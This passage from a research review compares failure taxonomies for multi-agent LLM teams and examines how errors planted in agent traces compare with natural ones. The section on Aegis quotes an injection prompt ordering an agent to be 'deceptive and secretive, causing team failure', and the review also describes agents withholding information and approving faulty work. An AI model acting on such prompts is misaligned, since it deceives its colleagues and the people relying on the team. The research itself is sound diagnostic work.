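Cemri and colleagues also ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B, with 100 programming tasks for each combination. For some of the modes, the table shows how many of the 100 traces contained each one.

| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
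| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unrecognised completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average number of modes per trace | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

With Qwen, ChatDev almost always continues for too long, while MetaGPT often stops too early and checks too little. Injected faults modeled on one team's natural errors would therefore be a poor imitation of the other's.

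The same figures show why an error's share of the labels can mislead. ChatDev repeated steps in almost every trace with either model, but step repetition made up 33% of the labels with Qwen and only 12% with CodeLlama, because CodeLlama made many more errors of other kinds.

Stronger models also produce different failure profiles in different teams. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but about one and a half times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate phases for reviewing and testing. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the other teams, AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent both repeated steps and approved faulty work.

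MAST's overall percentages are therefore averages over one collection of traces, and a different collection would give different percentages even if every label were correct. AG2, which worked mostly on maths problems, supplied 36% of the traces, and ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write programs, supplied another 46%. CodeLlama accounts for 200 traces, which average almost seven modes each, so it contributes more than its share of the labels.

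### When agents debate

A newer taxonomy covers teams that mainly discuss questions. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in which several agents answered a question, read each other's answers and could then revise their own. The questions came from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields, and the agents ran on open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and the taxonomy is based on these.

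The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance, covering reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models then summarised each failed debate, described what had gone wrong and helped to sort those descriptions into finer types. To test whether the taxonomy matched what people notice, the researchers had annotators describe the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing it. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted one of the finer types. MAST did not have this useful check in the same form, because its annotators worked with its definitions in front of them.

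Recovery failures, in which the agents either leave an error uncorrected or abandon a correction they had already made, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. Individual reasoning errors were most common in the first round. Consensus failures increased in the second, once the agents had seen each other's answers, and recovery failures became more common later.

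Across six sets of questions, the majority was wrong at first in about 61% of these debates, and only a third of those ended with the right answer. When the majority was right at first, it stayed right about nine times out of ten. An agent that was right while most of the others were wrong usually failed to change the group's answer.

This profile looks very different from MAST's, partly because the work is different. A team debating a medical question has few opportunities to repeat a finished step, and a software team may never hold a vote. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their debates leave out software development, long tasks and heavy use of tools. The two taxonomies also divide up failures differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

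### Failures that raise no alarm

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify failures by the final output. MAESTRO is a test suite that runs agent teams built with different software in a common setup and records their messages, costs and errors. Their failure analysis used three question-answering designs and six models from the Gemini and GPT families.

About 48% of the failures were answers that left out something the question required, and 28% were answers that stated a wrong fact. These two kinds, roughly three quarters of the failures, trigger no error message. Another 16% were empty answers, and crashes and timeouts together made up only about 8%. Among the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts.

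The outcome of a run can also fail to show where it went wrong. In some runs of a team that plans its work and then executes it, one agent found the correct answer, but the agent that revised the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. A reader who saw only the outcome would see a timeout and miss the important error, which was the second agent's misjudgement of a correct answer.

Even when the categories describe only the output, models do not always agree on how to apply them. One agent team replied that it could not answer because its tools could not find a politician's country. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. Ma and colleagues found that model judges often agreed on whether an answer was right but disagreed considerably about the type of failure. When a model assigns the labels in a taxonomy, the share of failures in each category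 may therefore depend on which model was used.

All these studies use tasks with a known goal or answer, so someone can tell when a run has failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines incidents in a working agent system in which no task visibly failed and every automatic check reported no problem. People discovered the problems hours to months later. Benchmark traces will contain few failures of this kind, yet these failures may be the ones an operator most needs to know about.

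### What is known about newer models

MAST's main traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are now old, but there is some evidence from later ones. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applies MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in cloud services. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 or GPT-OSS-120B. On these tasks, Cemri, Pan and Stoica report an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They describe Gemini 3 Flash's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as a cascade in which one small mismatch leads to many more.

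Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give more detail on the same three models. Step repetition was still the most common mode for all of them, and reasoning-action mismatch was also frequent. In a related analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the plan it had announced in more than half of cases. Two of MAST's three largest modes have therefore persisted in later models, at least on this kind of work. (The paper also prints a set of overall shares for the 14 modes, but these are the same as MAST's own and do not amount to a second measurement.)

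It is harder to say what has changed. Gemini 3 Flash had about as many failure modes per trace as Qwen in ChatDev and far fewer than CodeLlama, but the tasks were completely different. More importantly, the Gemini traces came from single agents using tools, so they provide almost no evidence on whether newer models are better at sharing information or taking each other's input into account. Finding out would require rerunning the old teams on the same tasks with new models.

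### Common modes and harmful modes

The studies above mostly measure how often a failure mode occurs (its prevalence) rather than whether the run would have succeeded without it (its causal role). A first step toward measuring causal role is to compare failed runs with successful ones.

For Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification is a much stronger sign that a run failed than step repetition, the most common failure mode. Jha and colleagues found step repetition in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. They found incorrect verification in 14% of successful traces and 66% of failed ones. If half of all runs failed, a run with step repetition would have a 45% chance of being a failure (0.59 / (0.59 + 0.71)), slightly below the 50% average. A run with incorrect verification would have a chance of about 83%.

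Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem, but it does not seem especially useful. The vast majority of the repeated tool calls they examined were retries of calls that had already failed, and they found no case in which looking at the same data again helped. In these traces, repetition looks more like wasted effort than a cause of failure or a sign of careful work.

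Incorrect verification also had the largest gap between failed and successful traces for the other two models, at 83% against 43% for Kimi K2 and 94% against 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. This is good evidence that the label predicts failure, but weaker evidence that bad checking causes failure. An annotator is more likely to notice an unsound check when it has let through a wrong result, so the label partly reflects the outcome. Difficult tasks could also produce both poor checks and wrong answers.

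Pitre and colleagues made a similar comparison with 500 successful debates, and 91.2% of those contained at least one error. Individual reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. The agents kept a wrong framing of the question throughout the discussion in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

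That is plausible, but part of the difference follows from the definitions. If a debate contains a serious error and still ends with the right answer, the agents must have recovered from it, so it is unsurprising that failed recoveries are more common among failed debates. The result for premature consensus is more informative, because agents can agree too early on a right answer as well as on a wrong one. Even so, the labelling was not quite even-handed, because the model that labelled the successful debates did not know how they had ended, whereas the procedure for the failed ones began by summarising the failure.

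In a small sample, a failure mode can look fatal by chance. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT and reported that unrecognised completion and information withholding appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, which suggested that these modes were critical. But their percentages correspond to only 22 successful and 38 failed runs, with unrecognised completion in four of the failed runs and information withholding in two. If the affected runs had been distributed at random among the 60, all four with unrecognised completion would have been in the failed group about 15% of the time, and both with information withholding about 40% of the time. Either mode may well be dangerous, but there are too few runs to show it.

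A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the same tasks again, as Cemri and colleagues did when they repaired ChatDev in response to its labels. Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same questions with and without access to relevant text. On questions that required several facts, this access reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

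The labels alone would not have suggested this remedy, since errors in using tools and evidence were about equally common in successful and failed debates (39% and 38%). Those labels describe agents misusing evidence they have, but the larger problem on these questions was that the agents did not have the evidence. A taxonomy based on what agents do in a trace can easily miss evidence they never had.

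### Which step was to blame?

Some datasets try to record the causal role directly by asking people where a run went wrong, a task called failure attribution. Who&When, the first benchmark for attribution in agent teams, contains 184 runs, and experts marked one decisive step in each. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a single answer is often too simple, and they built the MP-Bench dataset to test this.

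Of the 289 runs in MP-Bench, 169 used Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand, and 120 used teams that software assembled automatically. Three experts independently went through every step of every run, marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure, and explained what the agent should have done. This took them about 346 hours in total.

The three experts agreed on surprisingly little. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of how the team should have proceeded. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the step where they started writing code, while another may consider that step acceptable.

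Some of the disagreement could also be oversight. The hand-designed runs averaged 33 steps, and an expert spent about half an hour on each, so an expert could easily miss something. The MAST annotators discussed their differences and refined their definitions until they agreed, but the MP-Bench experts worked separately and had no such process. If they had met afterwards, they might have settled many of their disagreements, and the rest would be better evidence that several answers can be right.

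The low agreement in MP-Bench is compatible with the high kappa for MAST because the annotators answered different questions. A MAST annotator decides whether a failure mode occurs anywhere in a trace. Two people can agree that a team failed to check its work and still disagree about which of 33 steps it should have done so at. MAST's kappa therefore does not show that people can reliably locate the cause of a failure.

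In and colleagues also asked models to find the faulty steps, running each model three times and ranking the steps by how often it flagged them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the experts' ranking, giving the most weight to steps that more experts had marked. On the hand-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter runs of the automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for guessing. Models can therefore help narrow down where a run went wrong, though they do much less well on long traces.

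In the AppWorld trace, one expert might blame the phone agent for not explaining the username format, and another might blame the supervisor for not asking about it. Both could be right, because either message could have prevented the failure. A dataset that allows one decisive step per run could record only one of these answers, and a system trained on it would learn to treat the other as a mistake.

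## Can anyone tell an injected error from a natural one?

Who&When and MP-Bench together contain fewer than 500 labelled failures, which is very little for training or testing a system that diagnoses agent teams. Some researchers therefore create more by planting errors in successful runs. This helps only if the planted errors resemble the ones the system will later diagnose. Two groups tested this and reported that their planted errors are hard to tell from natural ones, but their tests could have missed large differences.

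### Two ways to imitate real failures

*Aegis*, a pipeline built by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, starts with a run in which a team solves its task. The agents use GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so repeating the run should give the same result, and the researchers can attribute any later failure to the planted error. An injection plan assigns some of MAST's 14 failure modes to each of one or more agents. On each chosen agent's turn, a second language model either rewrites the agent's input, so that the agent makes the error itself, or replaces its output. The pipeline keeps the run only if the team then fails. This produced 9,533 traces from six kinds of team, with an average of 2.6 planted errors per trace.

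For information withholding, the second model's instructions require it to make the agent hide essential details from its colleagues, and add: "The agent MUST be deceptive and secretive, causing team failure." The phone agent in MAST's AppWorld trace merely failed to mention the format of the username. But the second model's instructions also require a change subtle enough to pass an initial review, so the resulting message may look more like an oversight than sabotage.

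Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, model planted errors more closely on individual failures. They built a dataset of these errors to test CORRECT, their method for finding the step that caused a run to fail. They start with successful runs and a small set of failed runs in which people have marked the error. A program pairs each successful run with the failed run most similar to it in task and in how the agents interact. GPT-5 then reads both traces, chooses the step in the successful run that best corresponds to the real mistake, plans how to reproduce the mistake there, and rewrites the message at that step. The researchers instruct it to keep the agent's style and format, to stay within the agent's abilities, and to consider why the agent might naturally make such an error. The dataset has over 2,000 traces, on tasks that include science questions, maths problems and questions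 that require several facts.

Suppose one of the marked failures came from a team that averaged a year of rainfall readings, and its planner didn't mention that the gauge was broken on some days. The program might pair this failure with the successful run of the pulse program, and GPT-5 might delete the planner's sentence about the zeros. That would imitate the natural error much better than AutoInject does by corrupting a fifth of the coder's lines.

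The pairing is limited because a successful run contains no decisive error to compare, so the program can match only the task and the interactions. A match therefore suggests that some team once made this kind of mistake on a similar task, but it doesn't show that this team would ever make it at this step.

Even so, Aegis and CORRECT have a firmer basis than many alternatives. *AgentTrace* (2026), for example, uses 550 traces that a program generated from templates, with planted bugs from five general categories such as logic errors and data corruption. No team of agents attempted the task, so the text around the error is artificial too. Aegis and CORRECT take most of their text from real runs, and their errors follow patterns that people found in real failures. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also uses MAST's failure modes to write instructions that make agents err, and cites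 the lack of other real data as the reason.

### Distances between traces

Kong and colleagues compared their traces with real ones using an embedding model, which turned each trace into a list of 384 numbers so that traces with similar meanings got similar lists. They first removed details, such as timestamps and file paths, that would have revealed whether a trace came from Aegis, MAST or Who&When. They then calculated how far apart the lists were.

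One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each trace *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance from the other traces in its own group, real or synthetic, and *b*(*i*) its average distance from the traces in the other group. Then

*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*))

The overall score is the average of *s*(*i*) over all traces. It is close to 1 when the groups form tight clusters far apart, and close to 0 when a typical trace is about as far from its own group as from the other. For example, a trace whose average distance is 0.89 to its own group and 1.00 to the other scores 0.11. The overall score for real against synthetic traces was also 0.11, so the two groups overlap heavily by this measure.

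The other measure is the distance between centroids, where the centroid of a set is the average of all its embeddings. The centroid of the synthetic traces was 0.521 from that of one real set and 0.398 from that of the other, while the two real sets' centroids were 0.490 apart. Kong and colleagues conclude that their synthetic traces differ from real ones about as much as real ones differ from each other.

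This is true of the centroids, but the comparison is a lenient test. MAST and Who&When cover different teams and tasks, so a distance of 0.490 may mostly reflect the difference between tasks such as writing a chess program and looking up a museum ticket price. Synthetic traces could be equally far from both sets and still contain errors that no team makes on its own. Very different sets can also have the same average. If half the natural values are −1 and half are 1, while every synthetic value is 0, both averages are 0 but the sets share no values.

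Two groups can also be easy to tell apart despite a low silhouette score. Suppose each of the 384 numbers in an embedding varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for real and synthetic traces differ in only one of them, by six standard deviations. The typical distance between two traces is then √(2 × 384), or about 27.7, within a group and √(2 × 384 + 6²), or about 28.4, between groups. The silhouette score is only about 0.02, but a program using just the one number that differs would classify about 99.9% of the traces correctly. Real embeddings are less tidy, but the example shows why a score of 0.11 does not rule out an easy way to tell the groups apart.

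The score also treats MAST and Who&When as one group. The two sets are some distance apart, so the average real trace is further from its own group than it would be in a uniform collection. This lowers the score for a reason unrelated to planted errors.

### How much of the trace does the embedding capture?

A planted error may be one sentence in a trace of several thousand words. The embedding of the whole trace mainly reflects its subject, the agents' roles and the format of their messages, which hardly change when someone plants an error. Embedding the original successful runs as well would be a useful control. If they mixed with the real failures just as thoroughly, the test would have measured the similarity of the tasks and teams rather than of the errors.

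The choice of embedding model makes this concern more serious. Kong and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that by default processes only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They do not report whether they changed this limit or split the traces into pieces. If they did neither, the model would have processed about 3% of an 8,000-token trace, usually the task and perhaps the first message. Many of the planted errors would come later, so the test would measure almost nothing about the errors.

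Yu, Li and colleagues used a different embedding model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, to match traces in their diagnostic method. They shortened each message before embedding it and found that the length they kept made almost no difference. With 500 characters per message, the method found the exact faulty step in 12.2% of one set of runs and 19.8% of another. With 2,000 characters, the figures were 12.2% and 19.2%. This makes long traces easier to match, but it also suggests that such comparisons depend little on details deep inside a message, where a wrong line of code might be.

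Some differences are obvious without an embedding. Aegis traces fit within a limit of 8,192 tokens, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues found that about 17% of the traces in Who&When exceed 32,000. A program could therefore identify many of the real traces by length alone. Length reflects the team and the task more than the error, so this difference doesn't make the planted errors unrealistic. But it shows that sets that mix in an embedding can still be easy to separate by other means.

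The planted errors may also have a style of their own. When Kong and colleagues trained a model to diagnose Aegis traces, its results on those traces kept improving with more training, but its results on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then declined. They suggest that the model had begun to learn the stylistic patterns of the synthetic data. It could equally have been learning patterns specific to Aegis's teams and tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of trace can be told apart.

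### Do the planted errors fit their labels?

Kong and colleagues also checked whether their planted errors matched the intended modes. Three experts read 100 of the traces without seeing which modes the pipeline had planted, and assigned one of MAST's modes to the main error in each. Their agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.85. Their average agreement with the planted labels was 0.81, so the experts agreed with the pipeline nearly as much as they agreed with one another.

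This is good evidence that an error planted as incomplete verification usually looks like incomplete verification to a specialist. (It is less clear how the comparison treated traces with several planted errors, since the experts were looking for one root cause.) But a planted error can fit its label without resembling the errors agents make on their own, so the experts' agreement doesn't show how often such errors arise naturally.

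High agreement could even mean that planted errors are too clear-cut. Experts often disagree about natural failures, as they did in MP-Bench. Yu, Li and colleagues report that Who&When's annotators disagreed more than half the time, though about where the error was, not its type. In a fairer test, the same experts would label planted and natural errors from the same team, and their rates of agreement on the two would be compared.

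### Asking people directly

The most direct test is to show people both kinds of trace and ask which is which. Yu, Li and colleagues gave expert labellers an equal mix of synthetic failures and human-annotated real ones, without revealing where each came from. In over 120 hours of work, the labellers judged 47.1% of the synthetic traces to be real, but only 42.3% of the real ones. Since the two kinds were equally common, they were right about 47.6% of the time ((52.9 + 42.3) / 2), slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

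Some of the study's details are inconsistent. The paper reports four labellers in one place and five in another. It also reports that 94.4% of the synthetic traces fooled at least two labellers and 52.9% fooled all of them. If four labellers each judged every trace, those figures would mean at least 74% of their judgements of synthetic traces were wrong (0.529 + 0.415 × 0.5), not 47.1%. With five labellers, the minimum would be about 70%. Since 47.1% and 52.9% add up to 100%, the researchers may have confused a figure with its complement. On any of these readings, the labellers were bad at recognising synthetic traces, but their exact error rate is uncertain.

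The labellers may have struggled partly because they couldn't find the error. If experts often disagree about where a run went wrong, a labeller may judge a trace mostly by the text around the error, and in a synthetic trace that text comes from a real run. Including some crudely corrupted traces, such as AutoInject's, would have helped. If the labellers had recognised those but missed GPT-5's, that would be strong evidence that CORRECT produces more natural errors. If they had missed both, it would mainly show that people are poor judges of long traces.

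Still, this study is the best evidence that planted errors can look natural. GPT-5 evidently avoided obvious signs of editing that people might have noticed, such as a sudden change of tone or a broken format. This matters for injection tests as well as for training data, since a test will overstate a team's resilience if the team catches an error only because it looks out of place.

### What a trained classifier could add

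People failing to tell two kinds of trace apart is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a better judge might succeed. The total variation distance makes this precise. Let *d* be the distance between the distributions of injected and natural traces. If half the traces are injected, the best possible classifier is right with probability

(1 + *d*) / 2

At a distance of *d* = 0, the best possible classifier can only guess, and at *d* = 1 it is never wrong. Any classifier with accuracy *q* shows that *d* is at least 2*q* − 1, so an accuracy of 75% would mean a distance of at least 0.5. A judge who does no better than chance shows only that *d* is at least zero, which is always true.

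A stronger test would train a classifier on some of the traces and measure its accuracy on the rest. If good classifiers with plenty of examples still could not beat chance, the claim of surface resemblance would be much more convincing. The natural failures would have to come from the same teams, models and tasks as the injected ones, and have traces of similar length. Otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising a maths problem, for example, rather than an injected error.

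### Looking alike and behaving alike

Even a perfect result on such a test would not show how a team responds to the errors. In the pulse program, the tester has to notice that the average is wrong, and then the coder has to repair the mistake. The tester does not have to guess whether anyone planted it.

A person who compared a program with an injected error and one with a natural error might not be able to tell them apart, because the difference is in what the coder would write next if a colleague challenged it. Aegis and CORRECT both start from runs that succeeded. Suppose the planner tells the coder to skip zeros, and the pipeline deletes the line that does this. If the tester questions the result, the coder will probably write the correct program again, because it has already followed the planner's instructions once. A coder that left the zeros in because it misunderstood the instructions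 may defend its program or repeat the mistake. When Aegis alters what the coder reads instead, the error may be more persistent, because the coder can keep reading the altered text.

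## Do injected errors occur in the same kinds, proportions and places?

A planted error can look natural even if teams seldom make that kind of error or seldom go wrong at that point. Detecting such mismatches requires comparing whole sets of errors. MAST provides a shared list of error kinds, and *Aegis* reports how many errors of each kind it planted, so at least one numerical comparison is possible.

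### What an experimenter has to change

Rewriting an agent's message can directly reproduce only some of MAST's 14 failure modes. The table below lists what an experimenter would have to change to produce each mode and which fault from the resilience tests comes closest. These entries are inferences from MAST's definitions and the protocol descriptions.

| Mode | What the experimenter changes | Closest existing fault |
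|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | A message or a piece of code | AutoInject's wrong lines |
| Task derailment | A message | Evidence with altered meaning (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Information withholding | A message, by deleting part of it | Critical information loss (Jia and colleagues) |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | The action, but not the reasoning before it | Wrong tool or wrong argument (Jia and colleagues) |
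| Incorrect verification | The checker's verdict, plus an error for it to miss | AutoInject on a solver and a critic together |
| Disobeying the role specification | A role description | Overlapping roles (Jia and colleagues) |
| Step repetition | The routing of messages | Message loops (Jia and colleagues) |
| Loss of conversation history | The stored conversation | Deleted messages (Jia and colleagues) |
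| Conversation reset | The stored conversation | Deleted messages, in part |
| Ignoring another agent's input | The recipient's instructions | A dropped message has a similar effect (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Unrecognised completion | The rule for stopping | None |
| Premature termination | The rule for stopping | None |
| Failure to ask for clarification | The task itself, and every agent that could have asked | Ambiguous instructions (Jia and colleagues) |
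| No or incomplete verification | The checking step, plus an error for it to miss | Blind trust (Jia and colleagues) |

An experimenter can produce the first five modes by changing what one or two agents write or do, and these modes make up about 42% of MAST's labels. Producing the next seven, which make up about 43%, requires changing a role, the stored conversation, the routing or the stopping rule. Corrupted messages can still cause some of these seven indirectly. Zhou and colleagues, for example, list repeated work as a possible consequence of a communication fault.

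The last two modes, which account for 15% of the labels, often involve no single faulty agent that an experimenter could corrupt. For example, if the user who wants the pulse program never explains what a 0 means, the planner, the coder and the tester all work from the same unclear request. Any of them could ask about it, and there is no correct message for an experimenter to corrupt.

Missing verification can likewise be a gap in the team's design. When Cemri and colleagues added a step to ChatDev that checked the program against the goal of the task, its success rate rose by 15.6%. Without that step, the team would have skipped the check even if every agent had done its job properly. To imitate this, an experimenter would have to remove the checking step from a team that has one. In a run that would otherwise succeed, removing the step doesn't make the answer wrong, so the experimenter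 also has to plant an error for the team to miss, as Jia and colleagues did in their blind-trust test.

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) tested LumiMAS, a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour in agent teams, on failures that included invented facts, corrupted memory and malicious instructions. They match these failures to nine of MAST's modes. The five modes they leave out, which account for about 43% of MAST's labels, are unrecognised completion, failure to ask for clarification and all three verification modes. They acknowledge that the failures they tested provide only limited coverage of verification.

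Their mapping also shows that one kind of planted fault can cause several kinds of failure. They list invented facts as a source of lost history, conversation resets, task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch. The faults listed in a protocol therefore don't reliably predict which failures an annotator would find in the resulting traces.

### Aegis's proportions beside MAST's

*Aegis* attempts to inject all 14 modes, because its pipeline can instruct a language model to produce any of them. It contains 24,843 injected errors. Neither *Aegis* nor *MAST* compares the two sets of proportions, so the percentages for *Aegis* and the distances below were calculated for this report from the published figures.

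| Mode | Injected (Aegis) | Natural (MAST) |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | 6.5% | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Unrecognised completion | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Conversation reset | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | 7.3% | 7.4% |
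| Information withholding | 6.9% | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Premature termination | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 6.6% | 9.1% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.27, which means that about 27% of Aegis's errors would need a different mode to match MAST's proportions. The largest gap is in step repetition, which makes up 6.5% of the injected errors and 15.7% of the natural ones. The largest gap in the other direction is in information withholding, which is about eight times as common in Aegis as in MAST.

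Aegis took its list of modes from MAST but spread its errors almost evenly over them. Its most common mode is only 1.5 times as frequent as its rarest, compared with about 18 times in MAST. A perfectly even spread over the 14 modes would be at a distance of 0.28 from MAST's natural proportions, and Aegis is hardly any closer. Grouping the modes into MAST's three categories removes most of the difference, leaving a distance of only 0.09.

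Natural profiles can differ from each other by more than this. The distance between two profiles is at least the difference in their shares of any group of modes. When ChatDev and MetaGPT ran the same tasks on Qwen, step repetition and unrecognised completion made up about 66% of ChatDev's labels and 18% of MetaGPT's, so their profiles were at least 0.47 apart. Aegis does not closely match either team. The same two modes make up 15% of its errors, so it is at least 0.50 from ChatDev, and a similar calculation with a different group of modes puts it at least 0.44 from MetaGPT. Averaging over many teams hides the fact that a few modes dominated each real team's errors.

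### What else differs between the two sets

The figure of 0.27 can't be attributed to injection alone. Magentic-One is the only team in both collections, and it supplied 5% of Aegis's traces. Aegis's agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, while MAST's also used several other models. Aegis also has no tasks like the large program-writing ones that ChatDev and MetaGPT worked on.

Differences between tasks can easily be mistaken for differences between injected and natural errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a test set in which every coding failure is injected and most failures on other agent tasks are natural. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was correct on 65.7% of the injected failures and 20.0% of the natural ones. When only the 68 failures from the other agent tasks were counted, the gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the margin of error included zero. Much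 of the original gap may have come from comparing coding with other tasks.

Aegis records only the errors its pipeline planted, while MAST's annotator records every failure mode it finds in a trace. Suppose Aegis made an agent withhold the username format, as in the AppWorld trace, and the agents then tried repeatedly to log in. Aegis would record one case of information withholding, but MAST's annotator might also record step repetition. Some of the gap in step repetition may therefore arise because MAST counts the consequences of an error and Aegis does not. Running MAST's annotator on Aegis's traces would show how much of the gap this explains.

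### Planted errors fall on easier tasks

Aegis starts from runs in which the team solved its task. The injection part of the *AgenTracer* pipeline (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from successful runs. It picks random steps and has a language model corrupt them one at a time until a corrupted version fails. This makes sense because a failure can't be attributed to a planted error if the run would have failed anyway. But natural failures occur on tasks that the team did not solve, so if each task is run once, the injected and natural failures have no tasks in common.

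Jia and colleagues' robustness score has the same restriction. With GPT-5, Camel's score covers only the about 95 shopping tasks that Camel solved when no fault was injected. It excludes the other 156, where all of Camel's natural failures occurred.

The choice of tasks in which to plant errors matters because a task that is hard to do is often hard to check. Suppose a team corrects 80% of its errors on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. If an experimenter plants errors only in easy tasks, the team will appear to correct 80%. If 10 of the team's 50 natural errors are on easy tasks and 40 are on hard ones, it corrects 40% of them (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). The test would then report twice the true correction rate, even if every planted error were identical to a natural one.

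The separation is less complete for errors than for failures, because teams also make errors in runs that succeed. Pitre and colleagues found errors in most successful debates. Some protocols also inject errors into tasks the team would not have solved anyway. Huang and colleagues used AutoInject on every problem in their sets, including those the team would have got wrong without an injected error.

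AgenTracer's dataset could support a better comparison than the one between Aegis and MAST, because it contains injected and natural failures from the same six teams. For the natural failures, AgenTracer's pipeline replaces one step after another with a corrected version until the team succeeds, then labels the step whose correction led to success. Comparing the injected and natural failures would remove the differences between teams, though the natural failures would still come from harder tasks.

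### Runs that survive an error disappear from the data

*Aegis* keeps a run only if the team fails after the injection. The share of attempts that led to failure varied widely:

| Team | Attempts that caused failure | Agents targeted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | 34.1% | 2.9 of 4 |
| AgentVerse | 43.8% | 3.0 of 4 |
| MacNet | 51.4% | 3.6 of 4 |
| Magentic-One | 54.5% | 1.0 of 5 |
| LLM-Debate | 76.5% | 1.9 of 3 |

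These rates imply that the pipeline discarded about 3,600 runs of DyLAN, whose agents interact in a changing network, to obtain the 1,845 that it kept. Over all five teams, it discarded about 9,500 runs and kept about 9,050. The discarded runs are of little use for training a program to diagnose failures, but they are at least as useful as the kept runs for studying resilience, because in them the team coped with the injected error.

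The filter can also change the mix of errors. Suppose an experimenter plants 100 wrong divisors and 100 forgotten zeros in successful runs of the pulse program, and the team catches 80 of the divisors but only 20 of the zeros. The finished dataset will contain 20 wrong divisors and 80 forgotten zeros. A recovery rate calculated from this dataset would be zero for both kinds of error.

Collections of natural failures can have the same bias. Who&When, the dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), also contains only failed runs. Like Aegis, it samples the errors that defeated a team, which may differ a great deal from all the errors the team made. MAST's traces, by contrast, include successful runs.

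Other protocols avoid the problem by recording both the runs that fail after an injection and the runs that survive. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around an agent, made 3,868 valid injections of 15 kinds of fault into 297 solved traces, then replayed each one to measure how often a fault turned success into failure. AutoInject and the tests by Jia and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues also count the runs that survive.

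### Where in a run the errors fall

To make its synthetic traces, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* picks a step uniformly at random from the whole run and restarts the agent there with instructions to make a mistake. *AgentTrace* places most of its bugs early, with 60% at steps 2 and 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% later, in traces of 8 to 15 actions. It also sets the proportion of each kind of bug in advance, including 30% logic errors and 16% missing validation.

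Natural errors cluster in places that depend on the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, back to the step where each first went wrong. That step fell in the first three of seven phases in 71 runs, and in the last two phases in only five. The phases may differ in length, but this is still a strong tendency towards early errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds the opposite on some airline and retail tasks. If a run has *n* steps, numbered from 0, and the decisive error is at step *g*, its relative position is

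*g* / (*n* − 1)

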